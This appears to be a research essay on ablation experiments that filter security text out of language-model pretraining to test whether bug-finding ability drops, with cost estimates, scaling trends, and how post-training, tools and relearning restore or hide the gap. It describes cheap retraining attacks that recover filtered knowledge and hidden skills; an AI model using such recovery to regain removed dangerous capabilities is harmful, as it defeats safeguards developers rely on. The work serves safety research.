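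The simplest protection against memorized answers is to delete each test commit, its copies and any advisory that discusses it from every arm's training data, including the unfiltered data. Neither model can then recall the answers from training, and losing a few thousand commits won't noticeably change what the unfiltered model learns about security in general. The search for copies has to allow for small differences in formatting. The PrimeVul paper found that, ignoring spaces and line breaks, up to 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in older benchmarks were exact copies of training functions.

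Using only flaws disclosed after the training data ends also works, but the data may include the flawed version of a function, which was public for years, and not the later repair. This would raise the probability that models in both arms assign to the flawed version. New pairs that the researcher writes and keeps private avoid this problem, although they may be simpler than real code. Testing on a few hundred private pairs and a larger set of real ones would show whether the two sets give similar results.

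### Whether small models can already recognise real flaws

Epoch AI reports that AISLE, a security startup, claims some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, small models may be more capable than their CyberGym scores suggest, and an ablation could test models on real flaws sooner than expected.

Recognising a flaw in isolated code is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase, because someone has already done most of the search. The OpenBSD crash came from a missing check in one part of the operating system. A model that is shown only that part and asked to look for security problems has a strong hint that it contains one.

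False alarms matter just as much. A model that flags almost everything, as Qwen3-8B did with patched functions, would appear to recognise nearly every flaw in a showcase. Even its better result, on unrelated code, would be little help in a search. In a project with 10,000 functions and one flaw, at the rates in the table above, the model would have an 84% chance of flagging the flawed function, but it would also flag about 2,300 harmless ones. A tool that runs the code could rule out many of these, but much of the bug finding would then come from the tool.

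*SecCodePRM* (2026) reports that general-purpose models did poorly on a test of spotting flaws in partial code. Even GPT-oss-120B, one of the larger ones, caught only a moderate share. A 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge code security did best. This suggests that small models can learn to recognise flaws in short pieces of code, but that ordinary training doesn't reliably teach them to.

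AISLE's claim would be more convincing if the same models also reported no bugs in the repaired versions of the showcased functions and in most of the code around them. That would show that models of an affordable size have some real bug-finding ability that a filter might remove. It wouldn't show that training on code alone is enough for bug finding, since open models were presumably trained on plenty of security text.

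## How far results from small models reach

A group outside the large AI companies that wants to train a dozen matched models can afford a few billion parameters in each. The models that find serious flaws on their own are probably far larger, though their developers seldom publish the sizes. Even the 32-billion-parameter models tested on CyberGym in 2025 solved at most 2% of its tasks. An ablation in small models therefore matters mainly if its result carries over, at least in part, to models that only a large company can train both with and without security text.

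### What the runs cost

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter needs about two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out the adjustment. A run like those in *Deep Ignorance* therefore takes

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

We can convert this to a price using the assumptions in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). An H100, a common AI processor, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, a training run achieves perhaps 34% of that, and renting the processor costs about $4 an hour. Each hour then supplies 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the run takes about 18,800 processor-hours and costs about $75,000. The actual runs took five days on 128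 processors, or 15,360 processor-hours, so the estimate is reasonable.

The table applies the same prices to other sizes, with 80 tokens per parameter throughout, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Parameters | Tokens | One run | Three arms, three runs each | Six arms, three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 32 billion | $250 | $2,300 | $4,600 |
| 1 billion | 80 billion | $1,600 | $14,000 | $29,000 |
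| 3 billion | 240 billion | $14,000 | $130,000 | $260,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | $75,000 | $680,000 | $1.4 million |
| 32 billion | 2.6 trillion | $1.6 million | $15 million | $29 million |
| 400 billion | 32 trillion | $250 million | $2.3 billion | $4.6 billion |

The cost grows with the square of the model's size because a larger model also trains on more tokens. The last row describes a hypothetical model. The figures exclude failed runs, testing and salaries. Adding text back to a finished model is cheap by comparison. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the retraining attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

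### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford measured how a filter's effect changes with model size. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because they could not afford models large enough to show those abilities.

A token filter could remove the one sentence that mentions an out-of-bounds read from a forum answer about a slow program and leave the rest of the page.

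Rathi and Radford got the medical tokens they needed to train such a filter from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. About 600 of the features were medical. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder on the full training data would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token.

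They then trained some models with loss masking and others with removal, which also replaces each medical token with a placeholder so the model never sees the token.

#### Tokens against documents

Rathi and Radford compared the token filter with a document filter in 521-million-parameter models, at thresholds that removed 3% to 50% of all tokens. When the two filters made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered models were better at biology. The wide scattering of medical words helps explain this. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical words, and about half of the tokens in documents flagged by the document filter were not medical.

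Security text may be scattered in the same way through comments, changelogs and forum answers. But the classifier identifies tokens about a subject, and Rathi and Radford point out that different tokens may teach a skill. For example, a line of code that adds a bounds check could help teach a model to find bugs, even though it contains no security words.

#### The effect of size

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, the researchers estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the estimate was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute with token removal and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both filters had a larger effect in larger models.

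A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss of unfiltered models falls with compute C as A·C^(−α), and that of filtered models falls more slowly, as B·C^(−β). If a filtered model trained with compute C_f has the same loss as an unfiltered model trained with C_u, then

C_f / C_u = (B/A)^(1/α) × C_f^(1 − β/α)

When β is smaller than α, the last exponent is positive and the ratio keeps growing. For example, if β is 80% of α, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by 100^0.2, or about 2.5.

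A factor of 7,000 in compute corresponds to a much smaller change in loss, because loss falls very slowly with compute. If α is 0.05, for example, the loss is only 56% higher. The exact factor is also uncertain, because it probably comes from extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest model measured. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would train a model of about 22 million parameters, far smaller than any in the series. The finding that the factor grows with model size is better supported than the figure of 7,000.

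The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly far less often than the unfiltered one (the paper gives both a tenfold and a twentyfold drop).

When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A security ablation run at several model sizes should therefore use the same filtered data source at every size, or a change in filter quality could look like an effect of size. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, which is another reason to doubt that filtering only the annealing data would show much effect.

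### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein language models, which treat a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to fill in hidden letters. The team trained models of 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens, with four increasingly broad filters.

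| Proteins removed | Share of training proteins |
|---|---|
| From families of viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |
| From families of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | 0.26% |
| From all viruses | 0.88% |
| From all viruses, plus close relatives of viral proteins | 4.77% |

The team trained models with all four filters at every size except 3 billion parameters, where its budget allowed only the two broadest. Every comparison includes an unfiltered model of the same size.

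Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins at every size, and the gap grew with model size. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Predictions worsened mostly for the virus families that a filter had removed and changed little for the others, so the models evidently learned little about one family from the others.

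#### A test closer to bug finding

The researchers also tested whether the models could tell which mutations would harm a protein. They hid one letter and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the original letter and the mutant:

score = log p(mutant) − log p(original)

They then checked whether the scores ranked mutations in the same order as laboratory measurements did. The arithmetic is the same as comparing the probabilities of 9 and 10 in the shop's bounds check, and it tests judgement of a small change rather than recall of a fact.

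Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the rank correlation on viral mutations by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, but caused no significant drop in smaller models. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. Both gained about 0.23 on other proteins.

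This is probably the best available evidence that filtering can weaken a model's judgement as well as its recall, and that the damage can grow with model size. But the team trained only one model per condition, and most of the drop came from a single family, the retroviruses. The result also may not carry over to bug finding, because protein families have their own patterns, whereas a missing bounds check looks much the same in shop software and in an image reader.

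#### What it took to recover

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered models at predicting those proteins. They measured the compute this took in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations).

| Parameters | Compute to recover | Approximate training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | 1,000–1,500 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 3,500–4,000 |
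| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 3,000–5,000 |

Recovery at 3 billion parameters cost between $47 and $79, far too little to deter anyone who has the data. The cost rose with model size, but the step counts, calculated from the compute each step needs, make the trend less certain. Between the two largest models, the whole rise could come from each step costing more, with no increase in the amount of text needed.

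Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining. This conflicts less with the protein-model result than it appears to, because Rathi and Radford's larger models had trained on more tokens, while every protein model had trained on the same number. An add-back experiment at several model sizes should therefore report the retraining needed both in tokens and as a share of pretraining.

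### Whether larger models would lose more or less

Removing security text from pretraining may hurt bug finding more in larger models, because they would have learned more from that text. A small model may learn little more than vocabulary from an advisory, while a larger one connects the description to the code. But according to the reconstruction argument, larger models may lose less, because they can infer what is missing.

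The table shows invented scores that would favour each view, in points above guessing on a test of security pairs.

| Model | 0.4 billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 4 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Filtered, if larger models lose more | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Filtered, if larger models infer the rest | 2 | 5 | 11 | 18 |
| Filtered, if size makes no difference | 3 | 6 | 10.5 | 15 |

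If larger models lose more, the share of the unfiltered margin that disappears rises from 25% to 60%. If they infer the rest, it falls from 50% to 10%. In the last row the share stays at 25%, although the gap grows from 1 point to 5. The gap can therefore grow simply because larger models have a larger unfiltered margin, so the researcher should report both the gap and the share. The share is very noisy for the smallest model, where a one-point difference changes it by 25 percentage points.

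The evidence so far favours larger losses in larger models when a subject is left out of pretraining. The protein and medical studies both found this pattern, as did Roland and colleagues in models of up to 5 billion parameters trained without cybersecurity papers. Retraining those models on about half a million tokens also restored less the larger the model was, although that amount is a smaller share of a larger model's training. But apart from the mutation test, these trends mostly concern how well a model predicts or recalls material on the missing subject. They therefore give good reason to expect a widening gap on a security quiz, but much weaker reason to expect one in bug finding.

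As models get larger, losses may grow on flaws that depend on an obscure fact, like PHP's rule about hashes, but shrink on those that a larger model can work out, like a missing bounds check.

A trend can also reverse beyond the largest model tested. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a subject from the few examples that slip past a filter or that a search tool puts in the prompt. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes a related reversal with filters that select web pages for quality. Given a large enough model and enough training, raw and loosely filtered web data produced better models than strictly filtered data. The strict filter kept only about 2% of one collection, so its models had to reread a small set of pages, which would not happen in a security ablation. The result still shows that a dataset that is better for a small model may be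 worse for a large one.

### When finding no effect means little

If the filtered and unfiltered models find equally few bugs, they may be too small for security text to make a difference yet. That result would not show that security text makes no difference in larger models.

The scoring can cause this. Suppose finding a flaw takes ten steps that must all succeed, and filtering lowers the chance of success at each step by 5 percentage points.

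| Model size | Chance per step, unfiltered | Chance per step, filtered | Flaws found, unfiltered | Flaws found, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 45% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Large | 90% | 85% | 35% | 20% |

Filtering harms each step equally in the small and large models. But in a test with 100 flaws, the most likely result is that the small model finds none with or without filtering, while filtering lowers the large model's score by 15 points.

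Rathi and Radford first gave the medical exams to models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters, but even the unfiltered models scored too low to show whether the filter had worked. The protein study had the same problem, since someone who tested only mutation prediction, in models of up to 150 million parameters, could have concluded that removing viral proteins did no harm.

A smooth measure, which registers partial progress, would have prevented that mistake. Filtering affected the loss on viral proteins at every model size, including sizes where the mutation test showed no effect. For bug finding, smooth measures include the probability of the correct code and separate scores for each step of the search. In the example above, the step scores differ by 5 points in both the small and the large models.

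Smooth measures don't help if the ability is really absent. A model that can't follow a loop will learn little from an advisory about a loop that reads one item too many, so removing the advisory will change little. A model that programs better might learn a great deal from the same text. The effect of security text would then appear only above some level of coding skill, and no measure could detect it in a model too small to reach that level.

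A finding of no effect is informative only if the unfiltered model scores well above guessing and the test can detect a loss of the expected size. The pilot on released models trained with and without code helps check the second condition. Even when both conditions hold, the finding applies only to models with about the same coding skill.

### Combining many small runs with a few large ones

If the pilot covers released models of many sizes, it will also show roughly how large models in the unfiltered arm would need to be to score above guessing. The series should include models smaller and larger than that.

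A workable plan might use three arms with three runs each at 0.4, 1 and 3 billion parameters, which would cost about $145,000 at the prices above. The researcher could then train four models of 6.9 billion parameters, two with all the security text removed and two with randomly chosen text removed, for about $300,000. The total is slightly less than the $476,000 computing contract for *Deep Ignorance*. With only two runs per arm at the top size, the researcher could reliably detect only a large difference, but could check whether it fits a trend across the smaller models.

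Every model should train on the same number of tokens per parameter and the same share of security text. Otherwise the larger models might lose more because they had trained for longer relative to their size. Training length mattered in the 650-million-parameter protein models, where the gap on viral proteins was still growing when training stopped.

The larger runs can also test the extrapolation. The researcher fits a trend to the three smaller sizes and publishes a prediction for 6.9 billion parameters, with its margin of error, before training the larger models. If the prediction fails, nobody should trust the same line for models a hundred times larger, though a success would show only that the trend holds as far as 6.9 billion parameters.

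Going from 0.4 to 6.9 billion parameters at a fixed number of tokens per parameter multiplies compute by about 300, and going from there to the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model multiplies it by another 3,400. A consistent trend across four model sizes would be decent evidence about whether security text matters more or less as models grow, but it would not be enough to estimate reliably how many flaws a leading model would miss without that text.

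## What post-training and tools can add or hide

The models in that plan would stop at pretraining. These base models continue text but haven't been trained to follow requests. The models that find real flaws have also gone through post-training, and they work with tools. If the researcher tests only base models, they won't know whether a difference between the arms would remain after post-training and with tools. Testing only post-trained models is also risky, because post-training can hide or enlarge a difference that pretraining caused.

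### How identical training can mislead

Post-training may teach the filtered model to find bugs, so that it catches up with the unfiltered one. It may also draw out a skill that both models already had. A base model shown two versions of the price function might write a third instead of choosing one. Even post-trained models have skills that they don't use until someone asks. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 of their own programs, all of which a formal checker had proved vulnerable, and asked for a security review. The models flagged 70 of them, but the test included no safe programs, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

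Refusals can hide a difference. Suppose the unfiltered model could find 40 flaws out of 100 and the filtered model 32. After training to refuse hacking requests, the unfiltered model turns down a quarter of the tasks. The filtered model recognises fewer of the terms and turns down only 5%. If the refusals are spread evenly over the tasks, the two models find

40 × 0.75 = 30 and 32 × 0.95 ≈ 30

and the 8-point gap disappears. The simplest solution is to leave refusal training out of the experiment and to count any remaining refusals separately from wrong answers.

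Giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same reinforcement learning can also widen a gap between them. A common method compares several attempts at each task, so a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt earns the same reward. If a model solves a task with probability q and the reward is all or nothing, eight attempts all earn the same reward with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that this happens 43% of the time if q is 0.1 and 66% of the time if q is 0.05. A filtered model with a q of 0.05 would therefore learn from about 34% of such tasks, compared with 57% for an unfiltered model with a q of 0.1, and could fall further behind.

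### What each stage added in one study

In *From SFT to RL* (February 2026), Li, Yu and Wang measured how much each stage of post-training adds to vulnerability detection. They started from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and used about 19,500 samples of C and C++ code from commits that fixed known CVEs. Each flawed function came with its repaired version and surrounding code, such as the functions it calls. They split the samples by date and trained on 80% of them.

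For supervised tuning, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote eight analyses of each sample. A judge model discarded the wrong ones, and Qwen3-4B learned to imitate the rest. The team then trained one copy of the tuned model with preference training on pairs of its own good and bad answers, and another with reinforcement learning, in which the judge scored each new analysis. The team used paired scoring but also required a model to identify the actual flaw, not just call the code vulnerable.

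| Model | Pairs right, one attempt | Pairs right at least once in eight attempts | Flaw reported in neither version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B at the start | 7.5% | 22.2% | 87.6% |
| After supervised tuning | 15.0% | 34.6% | 79.7% |
| After tuning and preference training | 16.9% | 40.3% | 76.1% |
| After tuning and reinforcement learning | 21.1% | 47.0% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 21.6% | 42.0% | 69.4% |

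Supervised tuning supplied slightly more than half of the final gain and reinforcement learning the rest. Together they took about 400 processor-hours, far less than pretraining. They made the model more accurate, not just more likely to report flaws. The share of pairs in which the model reported the flaw in neither version fell by 18.7 points. Of that drop, 13.6 points went to correct answers and only 3.8 to reports of the flaw in both versions.

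These results show that a model can improve a great deal late in training, but not that late training can replace security text in pretraining, because Qwen3-4B had presumably read plenty of it. The model had probably also been through general post-training. The gain could therefore be a new skill or better use of an existing one. Mehta and colleagues cite an argument that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. The table partly fits this argument. The final model does about as well in one attempt as the original did in eight, but its eight-attempt score is also double the original's. Giving the original model hundreds of attempts would help show whether it could have found the additional flaws.

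Reinforcement learning worked much worse without supervised tuning beforehand, but too much tuning also hurt. Starting from a model tuned for five passes through the data gave a final score 9% lower, in relative terms, than starting from one tuned for three. The best amount might differ between arms of an ablation, so trying two amounts in a pilot would be sensible.

The reward matters too, since reinforcement learning left the model worse than before when the reward depended only on whether it correctly labeled code safe or vulnerable. Many correct labels were evidently lucky. In a check of 400 answers from the original Qwen3-4B, the model had correctly labeled 138 functions vulnerable, but it named the right category of flaw for only 16, and in 9 of those its explanation was unrelated to the real flaw. The better rewards compared the model's explanation with the CVE description, the commit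 message and the fix. In an ablation, such rewards would return some of the removed information to the filtered model, even though the model never reads those texts.

### How security text returns

Ordinary instruction data also contains security text. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched eight open post-training collections and estimated that between 0.2% and 1.8% of the prompts were about security. Tülu 3, a widely used general collection, had about 13,000 such prompts, or 1.4%. That is a larger share than the RedSage classifier found on the web, though the web figure counts tokens rather than prompts.

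Example answers written by other models are harder to screen. For *VulnLLM-R* (2025), researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the reasoning of two larger ones. When the larger models kept failing on a sample, the researchers gave them written guidance on that kind of flaw, such as a reminder to check for symbolic links when a program opens files. They removed the guidance from the prompts before training the small model but kept the answers it had shaped. *CyberFactory* (2026) reports a similar effect. Its teacher model followed a general written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities, and the student then worked in much the same way without ever receiving the procedure. Searching the prompts for security terms would have missed the influence of both the guidance and the procedure.

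Some developers now train general-purpose models directly on security tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the model must write an input that triggers a particular flaw, with tens of thousands of confirmed cases available from OSS-Fuzz. A researcher who copied such a recipe could therefore give the filtered arm extensive practice at the skill under test.

Weerawardhena and colleagues tried not to add new security knowledge in post-training when they built Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a conversational version of Cisco's security model. They cite evidence that teaching models new facts through fine-tuning makes them more likely to invent things. They also found that using a lot of security data in post-training made their knowledge tests less useful for comparing models.

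Li, Yu and Wang's results offer some support for the first reason. When they gave the teacher the CVE details before it wrote its analyses, the student learned to mention CVE numbers and flaws unrelated to the code it was analyzing. A student whose teacher saw only the code got three times as many pairs right. The second reason applies directly to an ablation, because the researcher needs to know what pretraining taught. But the principle is about facts, and practice at tracing code can presumably improve a skill without adding facts.

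### Whether practice on ordinary code helps

Reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rather than security text, could explain a model's ability to find bugs, since it rewards the model for noticing where its own code fails. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether such training improves vulnerability discovery when it includes no security tasks.

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, trained the large open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 ordinary tasks. In 1,000 of these, the model had to change a real project and got no reward if it broke anything that had worked before. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on all six coding benchmarks the team tried, though the 20-point gain came from solving five of 20 tasks instead of one. The team read the model's attempts from before and after training and found that it had begun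 to derive its tests from the stated requirements instead of from its own code. They concluded that it had learned a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge of the subject.

A model with that habit might well try n = 10 on the price function, but none of the six benchmarks measures bug finding separately.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) comes closer because it tests whether a model trained by reinforcement learning can spot wrong repairs. The model rejected 91% of repairs with planted mistakes of a familiar kind, 84% of those with unfamiliar kinds, and 74% of wrong repairs that other models had produced naturally. The skill evidently carried over in part, but these were ordinary bugs. The rejection rates also don't measure how many correct repairs the model would reject.

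Other results suggest that training on coding tasks does not help. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on software engineering did worse on three sets of capture-the-flag puzzles than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. A smaller version solved none, apparently because it no longer followed instructions properly. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) likewise states that training centred on code transfers poorly to security tasks. The VulnLLM-R team found that adding general coding examples did not improve vulnerability detection, and suspected their model had already seen similar material.

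This evidence is weak too. The software engineering models in *Cyber-Zero* were built on a coding version of Qwen2.5, so the paper did not compare the same model before and after training. The VulnLLM-R result comes from imitating example solutions, and Mehta and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning carries over to new tasks better than imitation does. An ablation with a coding-only recipe could settle the question.

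### One recipe for every arm

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Test every base model before any post-training, using code probability and questions with a few ordinary bugs as examples.
2. Choose a recipe in a pilot on a released model, then apply it unchanged to every arm.
3. Screen the prompts, example answers, tests and reward instructions for security text.
4. Train fresh copies of the base models on a coding-only recipe and on one that adds security tasks.
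5. Test the finished models with and without execution, code analysers and search.

Screening by similarity of meaning can flag too much text. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that 28% of the questions in one security benchmark seemed to have a match in Tülu 3, but only 0.6% did after a language model checked the matches. Removing too much is a small problem as long as all the arms use the same screened data. The safest source of example answers is a teacher model that was itself trained without security text, if it is good enough.

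The researcher also needs to decide what "coding-only" means. *SWE-growth* (2026) mentions Self-Play SWE-RL, a software engineering method that trains models both to plant bugs and to repair them, which also gives them practice at finding mistakes. It would be better to separate writing code from finding ordinary bugs. *V₁* (2026) offers a model for this comparison. It trained one version only to write solutions and others to judge solutions as well, and checked that training the first version for longer did not improve it. Mixed training makes gains harder to attribute. According to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), the reinforcement learning for Cisco's later reasoning model combined security, mathematics and instruction following. Scores on one general question-answering test rose by 45 points, so a gain on security questions can't be credited to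 the security tasks alone.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a way to train bug finding without any security text. The researchers took correct solutions to short programming problems and changed each in one place, for example by replacing < with <=. They kept only changes that made a test fail, which gave them 7,358 bugs. Half of the training programs were correct. The model had to either supply an input that exposed a bug or declare the program correct, and a computer checked the input.

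The reward in such a task needs to be chosen carefully because it can widen the gap between models. The team gave a reward of 0.3 for declaring any program correct, even if it had a bug, and a larger reward for a valid input. Suppose the larger reward is 1. A model then gains by looking for a bug only if its chance of success is above 30%. If the unfiltered model succeeds 35% of the time and the filtered model 25%, training could teach the unfiltered model to keep searching and the filtered model to call every program correct. The gap between their success rates would then grow from 10 points to 35, mostly because of the reward.

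### When a gap of 6 points shrinks to 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the random-removal base model chooses the right version in 62% of security pairs and the everything-removed base model in 56%. After the same post-training, which includes coding practice and some security tasks, they score 75% and 74%. Filtering would make little difference for a developer who uses this recipe. But the everything-removed model may have caught up by learning from the security tasks, so the result doesn't show that security text was unnecessary.

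The filtered model might instead have already had the skill and only needed to learn how to answer, or it might have learned the skill through coding practice. Training fresh copies of both base models with different recipes can distinguish these explanations. The table shows the gap each explanation predicts.

| New recipe | Skill was hidden | Learned from coding practice | Relearned from security material |
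|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred examples of the answer format | 1 point | 6 points | 6 points |
| Ordinary coding and ordinary bugs | 1 point | 1 point | 6 points |
| Security tasks on half the kinds of flaw | 1 point on all kinds | 1 point on all kinds | 1 point on practised kinds, 6 on the others |

Real results would be less clear, because practice on one kind of flaw may teach a model a habit that helps it find others. A small gap everywhere in the last row would therefore not rule out relearning. The format examples should be about subjects other than bugs, since examples about bugs could teach the model to find them.

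Reinforcement learning with random rewards is another control. *Aletheia* (2026) notes that some models improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with their answers. If random rewards closed the gap, the filtered model must already have had most of what it needed, because the rewards gave it no feedback about bugs. If they didn't, the skill might still have been hidden, because random rewards help only some models.

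The researcher can also give each base model many attempts at the same task. This is useless when the task is to choose between two versions, since eight random guesses include a correct one 99.6% of the time. It works better when the task is to find crashing inputs, which are hard to guess. If the filtered base model, over many attempts, finds nearly all the crashing inputs that the unfiltered one finds, post-training probably made an existing skill more reliable.

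Before running any of these, the researcher should check that the gap really shrank. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, the 5-point change has a standard error of √4 = 2 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 9 points. Both models might also be close to the highest score possible with mislabelled pairs in the test, in which case the gap could reappear on a harder or cleaner test.

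### How fast a model relearns

How quickly a filtered model relearns in an add-back arm is another clue to what it lacks. It should need few tokens to match the unfiltered model if it lacked only names, and many if it couldn't follow code. Comparing relearning speeds across several materials would be more informative than measuring just one. If a short glossary closes the gap as fast as a large set of worked examples of bug finding, the model probably lacked vocabulary.

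Slow learning is poor evidence that a model never had a skill. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a network on an artificial language with rules at four levels, then fine-tuned it until it stopped using some of them. When this fine-tuning was brief, the network relearned the rules at the three higher levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. After long fine-tuning, this advantage was gone. At the lowest level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression.

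*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) studied models after unlearning (post-training to remove knowledge). Models in which the knowledge was still more accessible tended to recover it in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). A filtered model was never trained on the removed text, so fast recovery must come from related knowledge, text that the filter missed, or, as Rosati and colleagues showed, the scaling of the weights.

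Models recover small pieces of knowledge too quickly for the speed to be measured. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), models edited to suppress a secret recovered it in one to three training steps, and the unedited model took two. When trained instead on background text that did not contain the secret, the unedited model gave the secret almost immediately, but neither the edited model nor a network with random weights gave it within fifty steps. A probe could still read the secret from the edited model's internal activity, so the answers alone did not distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge.

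The form of the training text can matter more than its subject. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models recovered forgotten answers after training on sentences that had the same structure but covered other topics, and not after training on related facts in a different format. An add-back arm could use product recall notices, which resemble advisories in form but describe faults in products such as kettles. If these notices restored as much bug finding as real advisories did, the security content would not be the reason for the recovery.

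Relearning from unrelated text gives better evidence of suppression. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that training on unrelated text brought back erased knowledge, largely by reversing the changes the erasure had made. Filtering pretraining data makes no such changes, so if unrelated text restores bug finding in a finished model, post-training had probably suppressed it, perhaps by teaching the model to refuse.

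### Search, analysers and execution

Tools can supply what a filter removed and make up for weak skills, so the researcher should add them one at a time.

| Tool | What it can supply | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | Whether a guess about the code is right | Give every arm the same compiled program and time limit |
| Sanitizer | The kind of flaw and where the program crashed | Shorten the message to "the program stopped" |
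| Code analyser | Rules that security experts wrote | Record what the analyser finds without a model |
| Search | The removed text itself | Use an offline copy of the web, with and without security text |

Search is the easiest way for a filtered model to make up for missing security text, since the filtered biology models answered well once they had the relevant abstract. The offline copy used for search should also leave out advisories about the flaws in the test, or both the filtered and unfiltered models could look up the answers.

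A sanitizer can hide a model's poor judgement by filtering out its false suspicions. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, all of them real, and they credit tools like sanitizers for that accuracy. With such a tool, a model that suspects nearly every function can look as accurate as one that can tell safe code from unsafe code, though it needs more attempts. The researcher should therefore record the number of attempts and the false suspicions as well as the confirmed flaws.

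Running a program is not enough to find every bug in it. FFmpeg, a widely used video program, divides each frame into slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It stores these records as 16-bit numbers and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one real slice gets that number too, and the program writes outside its memory. Automatic testing and human reviewers missed this bug for 16 years before Mythos Preview found it. The model evidently added something to the tools, but it could also run the program and use a debugger, so the case does not show what it would have found by reading the code alone.

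Small models may gain nothing from tools until they are trained to use them. Training on records of OpenAI's o3 searching for vulnerabilities taught VulnLLM-R to look up other functions. In an ablation, those records would be another source of security text, so records of ordinary debugging would be safer. Suppose that, after training on tool use, the filtered model scores 6 points below the unfiltered one without tools, but 1 point below when both can run the code. The filtered model would then probably be worse at predicting a crash from the source, but nearly as good at choosing inputs to try.
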